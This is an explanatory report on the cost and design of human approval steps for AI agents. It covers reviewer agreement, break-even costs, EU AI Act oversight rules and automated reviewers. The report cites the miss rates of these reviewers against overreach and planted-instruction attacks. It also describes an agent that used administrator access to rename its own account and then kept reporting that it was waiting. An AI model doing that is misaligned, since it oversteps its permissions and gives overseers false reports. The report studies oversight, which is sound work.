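If reviewers contradict each other because they apply different standards, it matters how much those standards usually differ. In Pochampally's study, three computer science students with AI experience independently judged 156 proposed actions, such as deleting a file or changing a calendar entry. For each action, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

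One student would have let the agent take 73 of the actions without asking, another 61 and the third 76. These totals are close, but the students often picked different actions. Their agreement on whether the agent should act, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.44 when all four answers were counted separately.

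In 26 per cent of cases, two of the students disagreed about whether the agent should act. If the shop sent the order to one of them and the cut to the other, contradictions would be common even if both read every word. The comparison isn't exact, because a student who chose "ask for permission" wanted a person to decide and was not refusing the action.

Agreement is higher when reviewers answer a more definite question. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people judged whether 100 attempts by agents had passed or failed, and reached 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with written guidelines reached 0.82 when they marked harmful steps. The tasks and the people differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the guidelines. Still, reviewers are likely to answer more consistently if the rule is "refuse any cut that leaves less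 than $12 profit per kettle" than if it is "refuse cuts that are too deep".

### Combining several reviewers' answers

Several people can also judge the same request, and the company then needs a rule for combining their answers. Pochampally's published counts imply that 44 of the 156 actions would have run if all three students had to approve, 69 if two approvals were enough, and 97 if one was enough. The choice of rule would therefore have affected how many actions ran more than the choice of student would.

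The table below assumes that ordinary reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time and a senior reviewer 95 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that each reviewer takes an average of 20 minutes to answer.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reviewer | 10% | 10% | 20 min |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27% | 37 min for an approval |
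| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 20 min |
| Senior reviewer alone | 5% | 5% | 20 min |
| Two reviewers, senior decides if they differ | 1.9% | 1.9% | 34 min |

Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all bad approvals but refuses more than a quarter of good requests. Requiring a majority is as fast here as using one reviewer, because the first two answers usually agree and the system can then stop waiting. The senior reviewer is accurate but soon becomes a bottleneck if they must answer every request. If they are asked only when the other reviewers disagree, they receive 18 per cent of requests.

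It is sensible to send a case to a human when a panel of AI judges is split. *RideWay* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, compared a human's verdicts with those of such a panel. The human agreed with 93 per cent of the panel's unanimous verdicts but only 79 per cent of its split ones. There were only 14 split verdicts, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The table makes rules that use several reviewers look better than they are, because it gives every reviewer the same 20-minute wait. In the queueing example, a single reviewer who received 27 two-minute requests an hour took an average of 20 minutes to answer. If three reviewers divide those requests, the average falls to about three minutes, but if all three must review every request, it stays at 20 minutes for each reviewer. Reviewers also make some of the same errors, as models do, so the real gains in accuracy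 are smaller than the table shows.

With yes-or-no answers, following the most restrictive reviewer is the same as requiring unanimity. The two rules differ when answers have degrees. If three reviewers would accept cuts of 20, 15 and 10 per cent, following the most restrictive allows a 10 per cent cut, whereas requiring unanimity on a proposed 20 per cent cut allows none. When actions are linked, it isn't always clear which answer is more restrictive. Refusing the order looks cautious, but if the cut goes ahead, refusal produces the worst profit in the shop's table.

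Applying any of these rules to each action separately can make contradictions more frequent. If all three actions are sound and each needs three approvals, the chance of a mixed outcome rises from 27 to 59 per cent. A majority rule lowers it to 8 per cent, but can produce a plan that no reviewer wanted:

| | Cut | Order | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
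| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three reviewers agree that the campaign should run if and only if the shop approves both the cut and the order. By majority vote, they approve both but reject the campaign. The reviewers should therefore vote on complete plans rather than on each action separately.

### The two-person check in the EU AI Act

EU law requires a form of unanimity for identifications made by certain biometric systems. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

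The rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face check that unlocks a phone.

EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake would do the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the requirement that people can override the system. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

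Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If two people check each match independently, both will confirm only 1 per cent of false matches, but at least one will reject 19 per cent of true ones. That is a good trade-off when a wrong match could send the police after an innocent person, provided that the two people do judge separately.

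Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX GmbH, says that one of the two people may be the system's operator, that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically, and that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. A log can prove that two people clicked "confirm", but not that the second person looked at the face before seeing the first person's answer.

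## What an approval step costs and when it is worth having

An approval step pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth more than the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses. For a single request, the condition is:

chance of harm × share of harms caught × loss > reviewer's time + cost of delay + expected loss from wrong refusals

Suppose an agent needs approval before it pays a supplier's invoice. The reviewer spends two minutes on each request at $60 an hour, which costs $2. Paying 20 minutes late costs $1. The reviewer also wrongly refuses three in every 100 invoices, and each mistake costs $100 to sort out with the supplier, so wrong refusals add an average of $3 per request. The approval step therefore costs $6 per request.

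If a wrong payment loses the company $5,000 and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong invoices, reviewing a wrong invoice saves $4,000 on average. If each review costs $6, approval saves money overall when more than 0.15 per cent of invoices are wrong, or about one in 667. If a wrong payment loses only $100, more than 7.5 per cent of invoices must be wrong for approval to save money.

| Loss from a wrong payment | Break-even if 80% are caught | If 40% are caught | If 13.6% are caught |
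|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.5% | 15% | 44% |
| $1,000 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| $5,000 | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

When tired reviewers catch half as many wrong payments, the break-even chance doubles. The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked. At that rate, checking $100 payments makes sense only if almost half of them are wrong, and a company whose agent makes that many mistakes should switch the agent off.

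Tired reviewers are also quicker, but the time they save makes up for little of what they miss. If the reviewer who catches 40 per cent spends ten seconds on each request instead of two minutes, the cost falls from $6 to about $4.20, and the chance of a $5,000 loss at which the step breaks even falls from 0.3 per cent to 0.21. A reviewer who approves everything unread prevents no losses, so the step is not worth having however little time it takes.

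### Estimating the terms

The loss should include only what the company can't recover. If the bank will return a mistaken $5,000 payment after $200 worth of phone calls, the loss is $200 and the break-even chance rises to 3.75 per cent.

The chance of harm should be the chance that remains after any other checks. If 1 per cent of invoices are wrong, the reviewer prevents $40 of expected loss per request. Suppose the company adds an automated check that catches 89 per cent of the wrong ones, the rate Anthropic reported for its own check on dangerous commands. Then only 0.11 per cent of invoices are wrong and reach the reviewer, who now prevents $4.40 of expected loss per request and costs $6. The benefit may be even smaller, because errors that get past the software may also be hard for a person to spot.

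Such small chances are hard to measure. A company would need about 2,000 invoices in a row without a wrong one to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.15 per cent. If the rate were exactly 0.15 per cent, a run of 500 invoices would still contain no wrong ones almost half the time.

The cost of delay is easy to underestimate, because a request also holds up the requests behind it. For the reviewer who needs two minutes per request on average, one more request adds about eight minutes of waiting when 15 arrive an hour, half of it for other requests. When 27 arrive an hour, it adds 200 minutes, 180 of them for other requests. At five cents a minute, those 200 minutes cost $10, while the request's own 20 minutes cost only $1. Counting the delay to other requests therefore raises the full cost of asking from $6 to $15, and the break-even chance of a $5,000 loss from 0.15 to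 almost 0.4 per cent. An approval step may therefore stop being worth having when the reviewer gets busy.

### Paying for a fixed level of reliability

Some organisations can't estimate what a wrong answer would cost them, but can say how many answers need to be right. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the least human review that meets such a target. In their example, a clinical audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states how confident it is. A clinician reviews answers below a chosen level of confidence, and the rest go through without review.

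The reliability of the whole arrangement depends on both groups:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The average cost per case is the agent's running cost plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. Chatrath and colleagues set the confidence level on one group of cases and tested it on others, to guard against choosing a level that suited the first group only by chance.

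One study compared 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per cent. If a review takes ten minutes, reviewing GPT-5.4's work would take 16 more hours of a clinician's time per 1,000 cases. Agents with equal accuracy can need different amounts of review because one agent's stated confidence may be a better guide to its errors. If an agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, clinicians have to read many correct answers to find the wrong ones.

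No clinician reviewed these cases, so the result depends on the success rate that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for reviewers. Suppose an agent's answers are accepted in 70 per cent of cases and are right in 80 per cent of those. If reviewers resolve 90 per cent of the remaining cases correctly, overall reliability is 83 per cent. If tired reviewers resolve only 60 per cent correctly, it falls to 74 per cent and the arrangement misses its target. Chatrath and colleagues sensibly propose stating the weakest reviewer performance at which an agent still qualifies, so that a hospital could test its reviewers against that figure. In this example it would be about 67 per cent, before any margin for statistical error.

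The comparison is useful for choosing an agent, but it does not show whether review slows the work down, because it includes no queue and no limit on the number of available clinicians.

### Turnaround and throughput

Review can increase turnaround, the time one job takes from start to finish, without reducing throughput, the number of jobs finished per hour.

Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. An agent now writes it, but a person still spends 6 minutes reviewing it. Even if the agent writes instantly, the job takes 6 minutes, so turnaround improves at most tenfold. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If the report also waits 20 minutes in a review queue, the job takes 26 minutes and is only 2.3 times as fast as before.

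speed-up = time by hand / (agent's time + queueing time + review time)

A better agent then helps very little. If the agent takes 6 minutes, the job gets done 1.9 times as fast as it would by hand. Making the agent twice as fast raises this to 2.1, while halving the wait in the queue raises it to 2.7.

Throughput is different because other agents can work while one waits. Suppose each agent works on a report for 24 minutes and then needs the 6-minute review before it starts the next. If the reports are evenly spaced, one reviewer gets these results:

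| Agents | Reports finished per hour | Time per report | Share of time the reviewer is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 min | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 30 min | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 30 min | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 60 min | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 120 min | 100% |

Each agent up to the fifth adds two reports an hour, and the total doesn't show that agents spend part of their time waiting. After that the reviewer is fully occupied, and more agents only lengthen the queue. With ten agents, a report takes as long as it did by hand, but the company now gets ten reports from an hour of one person's time instead of one. If reports arrive at random, queues form well before the fifth agent is added.

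A company that writes reports overnight cares about the second column, while a customer waiting for a refund cares about the third. The delay term in the break-even condition should therefore depend on whether anyone is waiting for the job.

### Is review the bottleneck?

Review is the bottleneck if adding reviewers would increase finished work but adding agents would not. The direct test is to add reviewers or agents and measure the change in finished work. None of the studies below did this, so we have to judge them by how well they rule out other explanations.

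The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

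Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. estimate that AI accounts for a smaller increase, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so even that estimate is uncertain.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

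These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew roughly 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review each person did seems to have stayed nearly constant, and the extra pull requests were handled by software or approved quickly.

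This is the best evidence here that human review couldn't keep up. The company's output still doubled, because it stopped requiring human review of everything. We don't know how much output would have suffered under the old standard, or how much the lost reviews were worth. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, so quality did not drop suddenly. He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. If those problems turn out to be small, many of the reviews the company dropped were probably not worth the time they took.

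He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. This fits a shortage of reviewers, but it is weaker evidence because the measurement excludes the wait for a first review. The AI-labelled pull requests also drew about 9 per cent more comments, so reviewers may have found more to discuss.

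A broader sample gives a less clear picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use got a formal review from another person, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But it was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so some of these people were evidently already working with little review.

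### What oversight costs a bank

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running a customer service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, frequently account for only 20 to 25 per cent. McKinsey presents this as a general pattern and gives no sample or method, though later accounts can make it sound like a measurement of one bank's agent.

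If the figures are about right, halving the amount of oversight would cut the variable cost by about 36 per cent, while halving the token price would cut it by about 11 per cent. Oversight can cost more than tokens even when people review a minority of cases. McKinsey expects experts in risk and other areas to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs when an agent signs up new bank customers. If they review 15 per cent at $4 each, oversight costs an average of 60 cents per run, which is three times the token cost if each run uses 20 cents' worth of tokens.

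Review can account for a large share of the cost without being a bottleneck if a bank has plenty of expensive reviewers who answer at once. The share also doesn't measure how much harm approvals prevent, so it isn't by itself a reason to ask for fewer of them. In McKinsey's illustration, the cost of signing up a customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people providing oversight.

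The balance between token spending and oversight also varies by task and over time. McKinsey notes that writing code uses many more tokens. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, roughly the cost of 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $77 an hour. In *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, Bautzer cites a newer McKinsey report that token spending could easily reach 20 per cent of banks' total labour costs. If agents use more tokens per task, oversight will be a smaller share of the total cost even if people review just as much.

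### Idle agents at Anthropic

In Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents working interactively with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

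News reports describe the agents' idle time differently. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, says that waiting for people causes 80 per cent of session delays. If an agent stalls for ten minutes in an hour-long session and spends eight of them waiting for a person, that wait makes up 80 per cent of the delay but only about 13 per cent of the session. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes after reading the report that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits Business Today's version better.

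If agents are idle 80 per cent of the time, their reviewer may be overloaded or just slow to respond. In the earlier table, agents are idle this much when 20 of them share one reviewer, because each report takes 120 minutes and the agent works for only 24 of them. The reviewer is then clearly the bottleneck. But a single agent is also idle 80 per cent of the time if its reviewer spends an hour and a half in meetings before starting a six-minute review, even though reviews take up only a twentieth of the reviewer's time. To tell the two cases apart, Anthropic would need to report how busy the reviewers are as well as how idle the agents are.

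There is some evidence about the demands on staff time. According to Business Today, the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Neither figure measures the hours that staff spend managing agents, since the first is a share of sessions and the second includes meetings on any subject.

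Business Today lists instructions, decisions and feedback, as well as approval, among the things agents wait for, so an agent that has finished its work and has nothing to do may count as waiting. Removing every approval step would not shorten that agent's wait.

Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary, an idle agent costs little if it uses no tokens while it waits. Wilmers and colleagues also report that employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they took up AI tools. The findings fit the view that attention limits what Anthropic gets from its agents, but they don't show that more review capacity would raise its output, or that the agents are waiting for approval in particular.

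### Paying for approval at a loss

The break-even condition treats one loss of $1 million the same as 200 losses of $5,000. A company can absorb the small losses and learn from the first few, but a single large one may destroy it.

Suppose a company worth $1 million makes 10,000 requests a year, each with a one-in-200,000 chance of ruining it. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the ruinous actions, approval prevents $4 of expected loss per request and costs $6. On average, approval costs the company $20,000 a year more than it saves. But it cuts the chance of ruin from about 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, and over ten years from 39 per cent to about 10 per cent. The owners may reasonably accept this, just as they buy fire insurance that costs more on average than it pays out. The benefit depends on reviewers staying alert, but ruinous requests are so rare that nobody gets any practice at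 spotting them.

Backups reduce the need for approval, but only for what they can restore. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model's analysis of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

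Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back. An approval step for changes to user accounts would have stopped this with one short interruption.

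These results show that a company shouldn't assume a smaller loss in its calculation just because the agent saves checkpoints. It has to know whether it can undo the agent's effects on other systems. The results don't show how often agents cause irreversible harm, since most of the runs involved answering research questions.

A company may also keep an approval step because somebody has to answer for the decision. In the Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. Pan adds that a bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

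Accountability is a stronger reason for an approval step when the harm falls on somebody else. If an agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may lose a house while the bank loses a few hundred dollars in interest, so a bank that weighed only its own losses would review too few decisions. But accountability doesn't always require approval of each action. A manager can take responsibility for a rule, such as paying all refunds under $100, and check a sample of the payments afterwards. This takes less work than approving 1,000 requests individually and is arguably more honest, since the manager can understand one rule but probably can't examine 1,000 requests.

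When nobody has settled who would pay for a mistake, companies may prefer to forbid the action. Bautzer reports that most banks block outside AI agents from authorising transactions because of potential liability. In a McKinsey survey of 46,000 bank customers, however, 72 per cent of those who use AI would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, although they would cap payments made without their approval at $500. That cap is plausible by the break-even test. If a customer values the minute it takes to check a payment at $1 and would catch 80 per cent of errors, checking a $500 payment is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 0.25 per cent.

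### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An office agent that tidies a customer database would normally fall outside it.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

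- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

A company could meet these requirements with an approval step, a veto window or review after the action, depending on the risk. The Act requires people to confirm each result only for certain biometric identifications, which two people must confirm. In practice, though, giving someone the power to override may mean giving them the power to approve. If the system's action takes nine seconds and nobody can reverse it, a person can override it only if the system waits for approval before acting.

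An approval step doesn't guarantee compliance either. A reviewer who gets a request every ten seconds and sees only the agent's summary can't interpret the output or notice a malfunction, so the oversight would hardly be effective. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

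Singapore's financial regulator also urges institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to The Business Times. Anthropic argues in its study of agent autonomy that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the break-even condition supports its argument for frequent, harmless actions. The argument is much weaker against a rule limited to actions that are both serious and irreversible.

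## Ways to ask for approval less often

A company can keep some human control over its payments even when approving every invoice costs more than it saves. A person can set limits beforehand, review requests in batches or check payments afterwards, and a second model can approve routine requests. These methods all save reviewers' time, but they can fail in new ways.

### Limits approved in advance

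A manager can approve a class of actions once, such as refunds of up to $100 or the command that tests new code. The system then requests approval only for actions outside that class. If 90 of every 100 refunds are for $100 or less, the number of refund requests sent to the manager falls by 90%.

A cap on each action doesn't limit the total. An agent that misreads the refund policy and pays 300 refunds of $80 overnight has spent $24,000 without exceeding its limit on any single refund. A second cap of $1,000 a day would stop it after 12 refunds.

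Lists of permitted commands tend to be too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had a similar Python rule.

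AWS recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, and never approving all future operations of one type. Riskier operations should need fresh confirmation at set intervals or be excluded from standing permission. But narrow rules take effort to write, and people may not foresee what they will want to stop. That may be why people who set rules in advance did worst in Yan's experiment.

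Companies can test for permissions that an agent doesn't need. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task once with all the permissions that a set of agent rules requests, then again with each permission removed in turn. If the agent can still finish, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious rules in its test and only three of 85 harmless ones, at about 22 cents per rule. One task may need a permission that another doesn't, so a company should test rules on the full range of work it expects.

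### Approving a plan

Approving a coding agent's 20-step plan as a whole replaces up to 20 requests with one. This suits how people already divide the work. In coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users also reject plans far more often than single steps, as described earlier.

The new risk is that nobody can say whether the plan covers a particular step. "Remove duplicate customers" might or might not include deleting their old invoices. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether users' instructions authorised 106 changes that an agent might make in office tasks. For 28 of the changes, neither yes nor no had a majority, and 75 of the 318 ratings were "unsure". The test deliberately included tricky cases, so unclear cases are probably less common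 in ordinary work.

A plan should state what the agent may change, for example "delete up to 4,000 rows from the customer table and nothing else". If the agent then finds 5,200 duplicates, it has to ask again.

### Batching

Batching leaves the number of requests the same but reduces interruptions. Suppose 12 requests arrive every hour, the reviewer needs five minutes to switch attention from other work, and each review takes one minute. If the reviewer switches separately for each request, an hour's requests take 12 × 6 = 72 minutes, so the reviewer can't keep up. If the reviewer handles them in one hourly batch, there is only one switch and they take 5 + 12 = 17 minutes.

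Batching requests delays the answers. If requests arrive evenly, they wait 30 minutes on average for the batch to start. Answers take 41.5 minutes on average, because the reviewer still has to switch attention and work through the list.

| Time between batches | Requests per batch | Reviewer's time per hour | Average wait for the batch to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 3 | 32 min | 7.5 min |
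| 30 min | 6 | 22 min | 15 min |
| 1 hour | 12 | 17 min | 30 min |
| 2 hours | 24 | 14.5 min | 60 min |

Going from hourly to half-hourly batches halves the wait and takes only five more minutes of the reviewer's time per hour. Going from two-hourly to hourly batches adds even less time. If batches are less than about six minutes apart, the reviewer can't keep up.

Batching makes approvals more likely to go stale. If the facts change once an hour on average and the reviewer sees only what the agent originally saw, nearly half of the answers from an hourly batch will already be out of date when the agent receives them. Urgent requests, such as blocking a bank card, should skip the batch. A button that approves the whole list would also let the reviewer approve 12 requests at once without reviewing each one. But a list can reveal patterns that don't show up in single requests, such as three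 refunds to the same customer.

### Veto windows

With a veto window, the reviewer has to respond only to bad proposals, and good ones go ahead at a known time. But somebody still has to look at every proposal:

chance of stopping a bad action = chance that someone looks in time × chance that they recognise it

Suppose a reviewer checks notices at random moments, once an hour on average, and recognises 80 per cent of bad actions. If they have 30 minutes to stop an action, the chance that they look in time is 39 per cent, so they stop 31 per cent of bad actions. With two hours, they stop 69 per cent. A reviewer who never checks the notices stops no bad actions, however good they are at recognising them.

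TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the networking company Extreme Networks, describes an agent that repairs a network at 2 am without notifying anyone. A 30-minute veto window would have delayed the repair until 2:30, when everyone was still asleep. Requiring approval would have delayed it until morning, which might have been worse for the network, but a person would have seen the change before it happened.

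The company can count only the minutes when a named person is on duty, or start counting when somebody opens the notice. The second option is safer but brings back part of the wait, because nothing happens until somebody looks.

### Acting at once with a period for undoing

An undo period starts after the action, so the action doesn't wait. The period can also last much longer than a veto window. For example, the agent can hide the 4,000 rows and have the database erase them 30 days later. If some rows belonged to real customers, one of those customers will probably complain in that time, so the company doesn't depend only on a reviewer to notice the mistake.

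Anthropic explains that Claude Code's automatic approval mode lets edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check because developers can review them through version control. Letting people undo actions could replace many other approvals too. Cosmic, a software company, reports that only 0.8 per cent of actions in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy appeared to be irreversible.

But 0.8 per cent of 10,000 actions is 80, and the system has to recognise those before it acts. As with the kettle order, some effects also remain after an action is undone, and reversing linked actions can disrupt other agents' work.

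### Checking a random sample afterwards

Suppose an agent pays 1,000 small refunds a week and a manager checks 50 of them at random. At a minute each, that takes 50 minutes instead of almost 17 hours. With n checks and an error rate e:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of refunds are wrong and the manager recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is 39 per cent after one week and 87 per cent after four.

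Checking a sample corrects very few mistakes directly. Of the ten wrong refunds each week, the manager finds one every two weeks on average. The main benefit is an estimate of the error rate, which the company can use to decide whether to tighten the limits. This works for small refunds but not for an action that can ruin the company the first time it goes wrong. The sample also has to be random, because errors found in payments that staff picked for looking odd are a poor guide to the error rate in the rest.

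### A second model that clears routine requests

A second model can judge requests that fixed rules don't settle. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the model makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass on the actions that the first pass flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent.

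It also let more harmful actions through. In 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found safer alternatives for four of those seven, so only three requests reached the user. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues say, sessions stop for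 a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

The sandbox therefore spared people far more decisions than the second model did. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this mode, advises users to adjust the sandbox's limits first if too many routine actions need review. A user can also overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the automated reviewer still checks.

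Both companies have published error rates:

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

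The companies wrote or commissioned their own tests, so the table doesn't show whose reviewer is better. The last figure rises to 9.8 per cent when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which Claude Code's automatic mode missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions.

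Cursor says its automated reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, compared with about 1 per cent in OpenAI's example. Cursor also says that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. A careful reviewer with something at stake would presumably catch more of the commands the check misses. Anthropic says the automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

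Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and a model graded the harm.

AWS is more cautious and recommends that fixed rules classify the risk, because untrusted text in a request could influence a model. A model's opinion is optional, and the rules recheck it. A company can combine the approaches by having rules send every deletion from a live database to a person and letting a model judge less serious actions. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer guarantees nothing and isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

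### Choosing which requests reach a person

If a model gives each request a risk score, the company has to decide which scores require a person's approval. Turan treats letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary request for approval. If every request for approval counts the same, necessary or not, the system should ask whenever the chance that the action should be blocked exceeds 2 per cent. If letting such an action through were only 10 times as bad, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

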